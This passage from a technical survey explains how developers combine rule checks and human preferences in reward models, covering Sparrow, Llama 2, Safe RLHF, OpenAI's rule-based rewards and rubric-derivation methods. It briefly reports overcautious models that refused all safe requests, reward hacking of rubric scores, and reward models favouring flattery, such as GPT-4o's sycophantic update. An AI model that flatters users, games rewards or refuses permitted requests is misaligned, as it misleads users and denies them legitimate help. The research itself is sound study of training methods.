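The simplest method is a weighted sum, which subtracts a fixed penalty from the preference score for each broken rule. A threshold rejects every answer that breaks the rule. A strict priority order compares answers on the rule first and uses preference only to break ties.

| Method | A (breaks the rule) | B (follows it) | C (breaks the rule) | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
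| Preference alone | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.5 | C |
| Penalty of 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 | C |
| Penalty of 2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | C |
| Penalty of 3 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | B |
| Threshold | Rejected | 1.2 | Rejected | B |
| Strict order | Third | First | Second | B |

A penalty of 1 puts B above A, but C stays first until the penalty exceeds 2.3. With a penalty of 2, a rule-breaking answer wins if more than 88% of annotators would prefer it to the best answer that follows the rule. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 73%. A fixed penalty is risky in reinforcement learning because training keeps producing more popular answers, and some may be popular enough to outweigh it.

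Even a penalty large enough to put B first may also fail to discourage C at first. In a common form of reinforcement learning, an answer becomes more likely if its reward is above the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. With a penalty of 3, the three rewards average 0.23, so training encourages C (0.5) as well as B. In this group, the penalty would have to reach 3.8 to stop training from encouraging C. This problem slows learning, but it fades as the model writes more answers like B and the average rises.

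A high preference score cannot make up for failing a threshold. But if every answer in a group breaks the rule, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A strict order still ranks C above A in that case, but it works badly with graded rule scores. If a checker gives one answer a 97% chance of following the rule and another 96%, the first always ranks higher, so preference rarely matters. Rounding the scores to yes or no avoids this.

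The fourth method is a constraint. The developer sets a limit on the average level of violations, and during training the penalty rises while violations are above the limit and falls while they are below it. If the penalty starts at 1, the model learns to write answers like C, violations increase, and the penalty rises until B becomes the better choice, which for this prompt would be near 2.3, where the penalty would settle. A real training run uses one penalty for thousands of prompts, so the remaining violations tend to be concentrated in the prompts where rule-breaking answers are most popular.

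Errors in the check can make a threshold give the wrong result. Suppose Answer C gives the limits as numbers of tablets, but the checker recognises only grams. The threshold then rejects Answer C, even though people like it best and it breaks no rule. A penalty of 2 would have kept C in first place despite the error. If the checker makes the opposite mistake and misses a real violation, C wins under all four methods.

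### Separate questions about rules and preferences

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, an early DeepMind system built around this distinction. Sparrow is a chatbot that can search the web for evidence. The researchers wrote 23 rules for it, such as "Do not offer financial advice", based on published work about the harms of language models. They consulted an in-house legal expert on the rules about legal, financial and medical advice.

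Annotators judged rules and preferences in separate tasks. In one, they picked the best of several replies. In the other, they saw a single rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then recorded whether it had. Asking about specific rules made judgements more consistent. When annotators rated the same conversations, agreement on whether any specific harm rule had been broken was 0.53, compared with 0.37 for a general rule against harmful statements. (The measure, Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance much as kappa does.)

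The team trained one kind of reward model on the preferences and another to estimate whether a conversation broke a given rule. For reinforcement learning, it rescaled the preference score and the average rule score to a similar range and added them. Sparrow also used the scores after training, to choose the best of eight candidate replies. For this it multiplied them:

score = (chance that people prefer the reply to an average one) × (geometric mean of the chances that it follows each rule).

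An almost certain violation of one rule lowers a reply's score fairly little, because the score uses the geometric mean of the reply's chances of following each rule. A zero for any rule would make the whole score zero, but a low chance has a much milder effect. If a reply has a 99% chance of following each of 23 rules, the mean is 0.99. If the chance for one rule drops to 1%, the mean is still 0.81. That reply would beat a rule-following reply of average popularity if people preferred it to an average reply more than 61% of the time.

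Rules and preferences conflicted in the experiments because training on preferences alone made replies much more popular but increased rule-breaking. Adding the rule scores reduced rule-breaking. The finished system broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations where annotators tried to make it do so.

The training helped with some rules, but not with those on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules to protect annotators' well-being, and Sparrow often found web pages that seemed to support a medical answer. The researchers also point out that many people who gave preferences had never done the rule task, so they may have chosen rule-breaking replies without knowing it, and such preference labels can work against the rule.

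### Llama 2's switch

Meta used two reward models for its Llama 2 chat models but never added their scores. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe how annotators compared answers for helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, following Meta's guidelines for each. In the safety task, they also recorded whether each answer was safe. In reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer was

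- the safety score, if the team had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer or if the safety score was below 0.15
- the helpfulness score in all other cases.

The helpfulness model has no influence on tagged prompts, so the most useful of several safe answers gets no direct credit for being useful. The safety model may partly make up for this, because a tenth of its training mixture was helpfulness data. The team found that including this data improved the model's accuracy on pairs in which both answers were safe.

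The switch resembles a strict threshold, but it doesn't guarantee that every answer that fails the safety check ranks below every answer that passes. Suppose the prompt is untagged and one answer has a safety score of 0.12, which becomes its reward. A safe but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.05, so it ranks below the unsafe one.

The published figures also show roughly how often the check is wrong. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The 89% figure depends on how common unsafe answers are. In Meta's safety data, both answers were unsafe in 35% of pairs and one was unsafe in 18%, so about 44% of answers were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the cut-off wrongly flagged about 5% of safe answers.

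Suppose only 1% of answers to ordinary prompts are unsafe. Out of 1,000 answers, the cut-off would catch five or six unsafe ones and wrongly flag about 53 safe ones, so about nine in ten flags would be mistakes. The true share of mistakes is probably lower, because safe answers to ordinary questions are easier to recognise than safe answers to provocative ones. Still, a cut-off that works well on risky prompts can do more harm than good on ordinary ones.

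Touvron and colleagues removed some conflicts between the rule and the preference before training, by leaving out every pair in which annotators had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. They did this because they believed that people would also consider the safer answer better. Leaving these pairs out stops the reward model from learning to favour unsafe answers, but it also hides how often people prefer them.

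The two reward models were less specialised than their names suggest. On safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with annotators 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The gap was wider on helpfulness comparisons, where the safety model agreed 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%. When GPT-4 judged the final chat model against ChatGPT, the chat model won more than 60% of comparisons. This result is little evidence for or against the switch, since the team did not test it against a weighted sum.

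### A penalty that adjusts during training

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) handles such conflicts with a constraint. The researchers, at Peking University, defined 14 categories of harm, and crowd workers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The workers then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the question "How to become a serial killer", a detailed answer would rank higher on helpfulness and a refusal on harmlessness.

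Separating the questions improved agreement, which is consistent with Coyne's advice to split annotation into dimensions. Workers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall ones.

The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The labels give the cost a meaningful zero, with harmful answers above it and safe ones below. The training reward is then

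reward = helpfulness − λ × cost,

where λ is the penalty that adjusts during training. Ideally, every answer would have a cost below zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead.

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give harmful answers. If eight safe answers each have a cost of −2 and two harmful ones each have a cost of 6, the average is −0.4, which meets a limit of zero. Developers can reduce this risk by using the method's setting for a stricter limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one successor to the method replaces the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs.

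Three rounds of training reduced the share of harmful answers to the team's own evaluation prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges found the final model more helpful than the original. Much of this gain may come from the data, because the researchers attacked each new model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers and used them in the next round.

The comparison with fixed penalties is a better test of the constraint. The team tried fixed penalties of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Low values overweighted helpfulness, and high values overweighted harmlessness. Even the best two, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjusting penalty in GPT-4's evaluations.

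This is some evidence for adjusting the penalty during training, but it doesn't show that a fixed penalty can't work. If λ settles at some value, training with that value from the start optimizes much the same objective. The best fixed penalty may have been one the team didn't try, such as 3. Changing the penalty may also help in itself, for example by keeping it high early in training and lowering it once the model is safe. In either case, the constraint lets the developer choose a limit on harm instead of guessing a weight, and a limit is easier to discuss with someone who doesn't train models.

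### Adding expert-written rules to a preference score

OpenAI returned to the weighted sum, but calculated the weights from examples. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), researchers wrote detailed policies on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, specifying which requests the model should answer, which it should refuse, and which it should refuse more gently. They had found that annotators without precise instructions could reward the wrong behaviour. For example, some preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is useless elsewhere.

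The team broke each policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The total reward was

total = preference score + w₁ × (probability of statement 1) + w₂ × (probability of statement 2) + …

The preference score came from a reward model trained only on people's judgements of helpfulness. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each prompt, from ideal to unacceptable, and ranked them according to the policy. They then used a short calculation to find weights that, as far as possible, gave each answer a total score at least 1 point higher than every worse answer.

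In the headache example, B would have to beat C by 1, which requires a penalty of 3.3. This gives a way to choose the penalty, but it only works for answers like those in the examples. If the model later produces a rule-breaking answer with a preference score of 6, that answer still scores 2.7 after the penalty and beats B.

The team compared three models trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers who knew the policies well judged the models' answers to about 350 prompts without knowing which model had written each one.

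| Training signal | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and safety preferences from people | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness preferences plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 combines the two percentages and is high only if both are high. The rules clearly reduced needless refusals compared with human safety data. Compared with helpfulness preferences alone, they improved F1 by only 1.3 points, with a standard error of 0.7 to 0.8 on each score.

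Only a third of the safe requests in the human safety data came with a low-rated refusal as an example of what not to do, and the first model trained on this data refused every safe request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues repaired the data by adding refusals by hand, and the table shows the repaired version. Better planned human data might have worked even better. Still, explicit rules are easier to correct, because a changed rule takes effect immediately, while correcting a data set means finding the fault and collecting new labels.

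When the team removed the preference score from safety prompts and used the rules alone, a smaller model refused slightly more safe requests. Results also depended on the grading model. On 518 answers labelled by the researchers, the largest grading model judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%. Smaller grading models left safety about the same but led to more needless refusals. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to tasks such as writing a good essay, where rules could forbid slang but preferences would still be needed to judge whether the whole essay is coherent.

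### Mixed rewards in 2025 and 2026

In most recent work, the rules are written as rubrics, and a weighted sum is still the usual way to combine them. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) calls this the default and distinguishes the choice of weights from the choice of how to combine the scores. For example, changing the weights in a sum can't give one criterion a veto unless its weight is larger than everything else an answer could earn.

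Several developers add other rewards to a rubric score. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, adds rewards for format, citations and use of search tools, but gives the rubric the most weight. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores, an overall score and checks run by code into one reward.

Other papers avoid simply adding up the scores for each criterion, because a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) treats this as a form of reward hacking. The paper instead groups related criteria and gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion in the group. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which deals with questions about images, goes further with a veto. An answer that contains an error listed as a "pitfall" loses credit for its final answer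 and for all the positive criteria.

Large developers publish less about how they combine rewards, but the Chinese company DeepSeek does describe its approach. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company uses simple rules or test cases for tasks whose answers are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has dropped the usual preference reward model and its single score. Instead, the language model itself judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

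This approach partly avoids the conflict by using different rewards for different tasks, much as Llama 2's switch did for tagged prompts. When a rubric item conflicts with general quality, the judge has to resolve the conflict in its reasoning. This is more flexible than a fixed weight, but it gives outsiders no number to examine.

Preference reward models are still in use, though. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue that these models capture qualities that nobody can fully write down. One of their tasks was to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' judgements. Every five training steps, a language model read a sample of replies, looked for recurring faults that the reward model seemed to encourage, and could write a new penalty. A second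 language model checked every reply, and each penalty the reply triggered took 0.5 points off its score.

With the psychologists' reward model alone, the score on an outside counselling test peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the end of training. With the penalties added, the final score was 3.80. This is encouraging for mixed rewards, although the rules came from a language model rather than an expert.

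It also shows where a weighted sum is more suitable than a threshold. Without the penalties, the habit of starting a reply with "Okay" spread to about 60% of replies. A single "Okay" is harmless, so a threshold that rejected every such reply would be too strict. A small penalty makes the habit rarer without forbidding it. A threshold is more suitable for a missing dose limit, because one bad answer can hurt someone.

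Rules and preferences can also conflict because a model follows the rules too well. In one experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the model from before training. A threshold would not help, since the trained model already does better on the rubric. The developer would have to improve the rubric or include overall quality in the reward.

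### Who decides what a violation is worth?

Any fixed weight contains a value judgement. A penalty of 2 in the headache example means that a missing dose limit is acceptable if enough people like the answer. A pharmacist would probably reject that if someone explained it to her, but she may never hear about it if an engineer chose the number for its good benchmark results. The other methods contain value judgements too. A threshold treats the rule as more important than any amount of popularity, and a constraint requires someone to decide how much harm is tolerable.

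Evaluations have the same problem. The F1 score in OpenAI's experiment treats disallowed content and needless refusals symmetrically, and the model trained with rules scored best. The model trained on human safety data produced no disallowed content, but it refused 12.3 percentage points more of the safe requests than the model trained with rules, which gave disallowed content in 2.7% of its answers. If a percentage point of disallowed content is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a percentage point of needless refusals, the ranking of these two models reverses. Many people would accept F1's symmetric treatment for erotic stories, but most probably wouldn't for instructions on self-harm.

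People can at least inspect an explicit weight. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that if an answer misses a required element, its reward changes by exactly that element's weighted contribution. Anyone who sees the rubric can work out the penalty for an omission and object to it. A reward model trained only on overall preferences also contains such weights, as Coyne argued, but they are much harder to see.

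This reply is correct but incomplete, because a weight's effect depends on the scale of the scores it applies to. A penalty of 2 is large if preference scores run from 0 to 4, but small for a pairwise model like NVIDIA's, whose scores vary far more widely. The scale can also change during training. Sparrow's rule scores were divided by their recent spread, so as violations became rarer and the spread shrank, each remaining violation would have counted for more even if the weight stayed the same. Adding another reward can also shift the balance, which was part of OpenAI's explanation for the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

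Knowing a weight and its scale isn't enough to predict how the trained model will behave. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. Making them ten times larger cut the share of answers with disallowed content from 3.8% to 1.4% but raised needless refusals from 9.7% to 12.3%.

Asking experts to rank answers may therefore be more useful than asking them to set weights. A pharmacist can't easily say whether a missing dose limit should lower the score by 2 points or 3.3, but she can say that B is better than C. Mu and colleagues' method turns such rankings into weights within minutes on a laptop, so an expert who disagrees with the result can change the ranking and have the weights recalculated.

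## Can criteria be derived from preferences?

Mu and colleagues used a ranking of answers to set weights, but someone still has to write the criteria. Several research groups have tried to derive the criteria too, by looking for properties that would account for which answers people chose. Part of the appeal is that an expert can compare two answers much faster than she can write a rubric. Preferences may also reflect qualities that rubric writers leave out, as the lawyers' comparisons in *JudgmentBench* suggested.

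### From a choice to a criterion

In the headache record, the annotator preferred Response 1. A language model that reads both responses and knows which one won might propose three criteria:

- States the daily limit for both drugs.
- Contains numbers.
- Does not advise seeing a doctor.

Response 1 meets all three and Response 2 meets none, so this one choice can't show which of them mattered. Developers therefore test proposals on human labels before using them, usually in four steps:

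1. A language model reads a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and proposes criteria that favour the chosen one.
2. An LLM judge applies the criteria to pairs of answers without seeing which answer people chose.
3. The developer discards criteria that too often favour the rejected answer.
4. The judge scores new answers on the remaining criteria.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses this procedure to summarise a data set as a short list of principles. Before testing the proposed principles, it groups similar ones and keeps one from each group at random. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) objects that this random choice can keep a weak principle inferred from a single pair and discard a better one.

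*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measures each principle by its coverage, the share of pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy, the share of those pairs on which it favours the chosen answer. A principle about daily drug limits might be very accurate but have almost no coverage in a general data set. "Is more helpful" applies to nearly every pair but leaves the judge to decide what helpfulness means.

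The test pairs also need to be new. Clifford and colleagues selected 30 principles that together best reproduced the choices in a set of training pairs, counting each applicable principle as one vote. On average across three public data sets and six language models, the principles matched 69.5% of the choices in those pairs but only 60.7% in new ones. Chance would give 50%, so the principles lost nearly half of their advantage over chance on new pairs.

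### Learning to write a rubric for each prompt

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, derive a separate rubric for each prompt. A language model is given the prompt, the answers and their ranking, and writes hard rules and looser principles, like those in the museum curator's rubric. The hard rules come from the user's explicit instructions, and the principles describe broader qualities that separate the better answer from the worse one. The same model then judges the pair with the rubric, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the verdict matches the stored preference.

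The researchers used the surviving rubrics to train one model to write criteria from a prompt alone and another to choose between answers using those criteria. The two 8-billion-parameter models averaged 70.1 on ten tests of reward models, 8.4 points above the best earlier model of similar size. The same base model scored 57.7 when it wrote and applied rubrics without this training. The training therefore helped, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of contrasting answers from the effect of filtering.

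The gain was largest on tests of following instructions. On one such test, the new model scored 34.4, while the earlier model with the best average scored 20.6. On NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 human preferences, the scores were 67.0 and 65.2. The derived rubrics seem to have helped more with checking explicit rules than with predicting what people like.

The filter is also fairly weak when a prompt has only two answers, because the rubric has to pass just one test. A useless rubric will pass half the time if the judge guesses, and more often if the judge would have picked the right answer without it. Many of the stored preferences came from models rather than people. GPT-4 judged the UltraFeedback answers, and reward models ranked the answers to science and medical questions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying data and models.

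*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used experts' choices instead. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs, and the majority choice became the label. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write a weighted rubric from the research question alone. An LLM judge scored both reports with each new rubric. The rubric earned +1 if the preferred report scored higher and −1 otherwise. The reward also included a language model's assessment of the rubric and a penalty for faulty formatting.

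To test whether better rubrics lead to better reports, the team trained a research agent using several kinds of rubric. Before training, the agent scored 41.8 on a benchmark of research reports.

| Source of the rubrics | Expert choices matched | Agent's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5, for each question | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| A smaller model that imitates GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% | 43.4 |
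| The same smaller model, trained with experts' choices | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The experts' choices seem to have contributed more than the language model's opinion. Training on the choices without the opinion gave 64.8%, while training on the opinion without the choices gave 61.5%. The agent's benchmark scores improved greatly, but LLM judges produce those scores, so experts might not prefer the new reports by as much.

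Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs (a kappa of about 0.43), and Lv and colleagues treat that percentage as a practical upper limit for the rubrics. The real limit is probably higher, because each label is the majority of three judgements. If each expert had an 83% chance of taking the prevailing view on every pair, two experts would agree about as often as these did, but a rubric that always picked the prevailing view would match 92% of the labels. The limit would be as low as 71% only if the experts agreed completely on some pairs and chose at random on the rest.

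### Adding criteria during training

Experts who write a rubric before training can't foresee every habit the model will develop. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with a human-written rubric and adds criteria as training proceeds. In one of its examples, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that mentions this and adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid gets the same 9 points as one that usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

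The team built two data sets with human-written rubrics. The generalist set has 1,500 training prompts from real users, with an average of 10.4 criteria per prompt. The expert set has 1,864 training prompts in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, with an average of 18.0. For each prompt that comes up in training:

1. The current model and a comparison model each write eight answers. The comparison model is either the model from before training or the one from the previous step.
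2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in eight pairs. It lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns the useful ones into criteria with positive weights.
3. A language model merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the current model's answers on the old and new criteria together, and the result becomes the reward.

No person compares these answers, so o3-mini has no human preference labels and must itself determine which differences are improvements. The method therefore derives criteria from comparisons, but the only human judgement it uses is in the original rubric.

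The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, using the previous step's model for comparison. AlpacaEval, like Arena-Hard, uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Measure | Before training | Human-written rubric | Plus criteria from single answers | Plus criteria from comparisons |
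|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 30.0 | 46.4 | 48.1 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 50.0 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 56.5 |
| Score on generalist rubrics | 55.4 | 61.0 | 62.9 | 63.2 |
| Score on expert rubrics | 33.6 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 41.5 |
| GPQA | 34.7 | 36.2 | 33.6 | 38.1 |

Adding criteria from comparisons beat the fixed rubric on every measure. The largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, falls to 2.4 after adjustment for length, so longer answers probably explain much of it. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, comparing answers worked clearly better than reading them one at a time, but it made little difference to scores on the human-written rubrics.

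Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. They compare each training update with the one a complete rubric would produce, and prove that the gap is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 10 and the method finds some with a weight of 4, the limit on the gap falls by 40%. However, the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric is correct, and adding a mistaken one with a weight of 4 would raise the limit by as much as adding a correct one of the same weight lowers it.

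### Extracting a rubric from a reward model

Developers can also look for criteria that explain an existing reward model's choices. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI do this with a method called ARGO, which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write rubrics. An LLM judge compares pairs of answers using each rubric, and the rubric earns a higher reward the closer the judge's probabilities are to the reward model's. They also revise the instructions for writing rubrics based on earlier attempts.

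The researchers applied ARGO to reward models trained on the preferences of two groups. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for Population A put relevance and concrete results, such as code or lists, ahead of accuracy, and valued those results even when they contained minor errors. It also described a tendency to favour answers that accept the user's premise and confidently affirm the user's view, and to penalise caution. They warn that training on such preferences could amplify flattery.

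The rubric for Population B put more weight on accuracy and following instructions. It penalised invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. It also favoured refusals under 60 words. Expertise may not explain all of these differences, because the two groups judged different prompts and answers.

ARGO revealed another bias in a reward model for web pages. The model scored a well-laid-out page with broken buttons higher than a plainer one. The extracted rubric gave more weight to content, layout and typography than to whether the page worked. The annotators had compared the pages' appearance, so the bias came at least partly from what the developers had asked them to judge.

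On Population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's choices reached about 76% accuracy, compared with 64% for rubrics trained on people's raw choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out random errors in human judgements. This is plausible, but the reward model may also have smoothed out real disagreements, so a rubric that predicts it more accurately doesn't necessarily predict people more accurately.

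Early rubrics for Population B had elaborate rules, such as a cap on the overall score for any answer with an invented citation. Later ones were more accurate but dropped most of the caps and weights, leaving the judge to combine the criteria. Such a rubric is easier to read, but it explains less of the decision. Clifford and colleagues measured how much this step can matter by applying the same principles with an LLM judge and with a simple majority vote. The two methods chose the same answer only 73.4% of the time, or 78.4% after the researchers improved the principles.

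### When a criterion predicts choices without explaining them

A criterion can match people's choices because it describes their reason for choosing, or because it tends to occur together with that reason. Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers and care only about completeness. They choose the more complete answer 80% of the time and the less complete one by mistake in the rest. In 90 of the pairs, the more complete answer is also longer, because covering more points takes more words.

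| Criterion | Choices matched in the 90 pairs where the more complete answer is longer | Choices matched in the 10 pairs where it is shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complete, with a perfect judge | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| More complete, with a judge that is right 85% of the time | 64 | 7 | 71 |
| Longer | 72 | 2 | 74 |

Length matches 74 of the 100 choices, although it influenced none of them. Completeness, the true reason for the choices, would match 80 if the judge always identified the more complete answer. But completeness is harder to assess than length, and if the judge is right 85% of the time, completeness matches only 71 choices (0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71). A developer who kept the criterion that best predicted the choices would therefore keep length instead of completeness.

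More pairs of the same kind wouldn't correct this mistake. The useful evidence comes from the ten pairs where the more complete answer is shorter. Annotators chose the shorter answer in eight of them, which they would rarely have done if they had been choosing answers for their length. A developer can create more such pairs by padding an answer without adding information, or by shortening one without removing any. The lawyers' test with reversed lengths was an imperfect version of this.

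The distinction matters in training because a model can make an answer longer without making it more complete. A length criterion would always reward such padding, even though these annotators would have no reason to prefer it.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) address the same problem in reward models. They ask a language model to change one property of an answer and leave everything else alone, then check how much the reward changes. But the rewrite often changes other properties too. In one test, the researchers added spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. When the language model rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. A simple comparison would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

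The remedy is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original property, and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite began with a vowel again but kept the correct spelling, and its reward was still −5.6, so the first letter had no effect. For several leading reward models, this method gave a much smaller effect of length than comparing average rewards did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the apparent bias towards long answers may come mainly from the simpler measurement. Their method works only if the side effects of rewriting are similar in both directions and don't change the effect of the property under study.

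A data set may also lack the contrasts needed to detect a reason. For example, it can't show whether annotators prefer warmth if the two answers in every pair are equally warm. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, therefore separate the preferences a data set can measure from those annotators express. In seven data sets, a few interpretable features accounted for most of the signal that predicts choices. But different lists of criteria can predict choices equally well, as Clifford and colleagues found, so good prediction doesn't show that a list contains the annotators' actual reasons.

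### Asking people for their reasons

What people write about their choices is another source of evidence. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) collected 3,853 critiques from 411 finance professionals. For each of 520 questions about companies, professionals compared three AI-written answers, chose the best, and wrote what they liked about it and what they would improve.

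Nine professionals judged answers to a question about T-Mobile's average profit margin over five years. All nine chose the answer with a table of figures and extra measures of profitability. Their votes alone don't show whether they valued the table, the exact figures or the extra measures, but their comments give some of their reasons. One found a rival answer less reliable because it used approximate figures, and another liked the extra information and the combination of text and table.

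The researchers read the comments from 1,042 evaluations and grouped them into themes. Depth of information appeared in 38% of evaluations, and clarity and brevity in 30%. The most common requests were for better section headings (20%), summaries or tables (18%) and sources (13%). They also noticed that the meaning of "brief" varied by question, so no single word limit could serve as a criterion.

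A language model also analysed the comments. It worked faster and produced broader recommendations, which the researchers used in later stages. But it also inferred expectations that the professionals had not always stated, such as comparisons with a company's competitors. These inferences may be good guesses about what finance professionals want, but they are weaker evidence of why the professionals preferred a particular answer.

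The resulting rubric covers depth, clarity and brevity, structure, summaries and tables, and citations, but has no separate item for accuracy. The professionals spent less than five minutes on each set of three answers and probably checked few of the figures, so their comments would seldom reveal errors in them. Ling and colleagues recommend the method for judging usefulness and communication, and advise extra checks where precise facts matter.

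They also compared comments with votes as a guide for revising answers. Another 100 professionals rated the original answers 6.87 out of 10 on average, answers revised using comments 7.33, and answers revised using only votes 7.29. Written reasons had no clear advantage on average, although they may still help explain what a vote meant. They can also misrepresent motives, since someone swayed by an answer's length may honestly describe it as thorough.

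### What expert review can correct

An expert who reads the derived criteria can correct many of their faults. In the headache example, a pharmacist would replace "contains numbers" with the correct limits and delete "does not advise seeing a doctor" because it could discourage a useful warning. She could also add requirements that cannot be derived from the comparisons, such as a warning about stomach ulcers that every answer leaves out.

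Such edits can make a rubric a better standard but a worse description of people's preferences. The criterion "Accepts the user's premise" may describe what Population A rewarded, so deleting it could lower the rubric's agreement with that group. A developer who tests every edit by how well the edited rubric predicts the original choices might then restore the bias that the expert removed.

An expert can't tell from reading a criterion whether it caused annotators' choices. "Covers all the important points" sounds more sensible than "is long", and an expert could easily approve it even if annotators had chosen by length. To find out, the developer needs pairs in which one answer is longer and the other covers more of the important points. The expert also needs to see how the judge applies the criterion, because Clifford and colleagues found that different language models often chose different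 answers when applying the same principle.

Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably an edit to a rubric changes the behaviour of a model trained on it. They propose training models on edited rubrics and measuring whether the unwanted behaviour becomes rarer and whether new problems appear. Editing the extracted rubric leaves the original reward model unchanged, so a developer who keeps using that reward model will keep rewarding the same bias.

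## How do the trained models behave?

A reward model with a higher benchmark score does not always produce a better assistant, as NVIDIA found with its multilingual reward model. The result of comparing two kinds of feedback can therefore depend on whether researchers measure the reward model's accuracy, the trained model's benchmark score, or people's judgements of its answers. People's judgements are closest to what users experience, but they are the scarcest evidence because they cost the most.

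### The same workers, two kinds of feedback

An early experiment came close to a direct comparison. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had 15 selected crowd workers judge answers to factual questions in two ways. Each question came with passages containing the relevant information. The answers came from T5-large, a small language model trained to imitate 1,000 human-written examples.

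In one task, workers marked the errors in a single answer. They looked for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, incorrect or unverifiable facts, and missing information. In the other, they compared four answers to the same question in pairs. They were supposed to consider every error they could find but recorded only which answer was better. Each task took about six minutes per question.

Two workers agreed on relevance for 83% of sentence parts, on factual errors for 92% of sentences, and on completeness for 85% of answers. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Workers called 75% of answers incomplete, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. The 85% agreement on completeness therefore corresponds to a kappa of 0.6. Wu and colleagues report lower agreement on preferences. As with Sparrow's rules, specific questions gave more consistent judgements.

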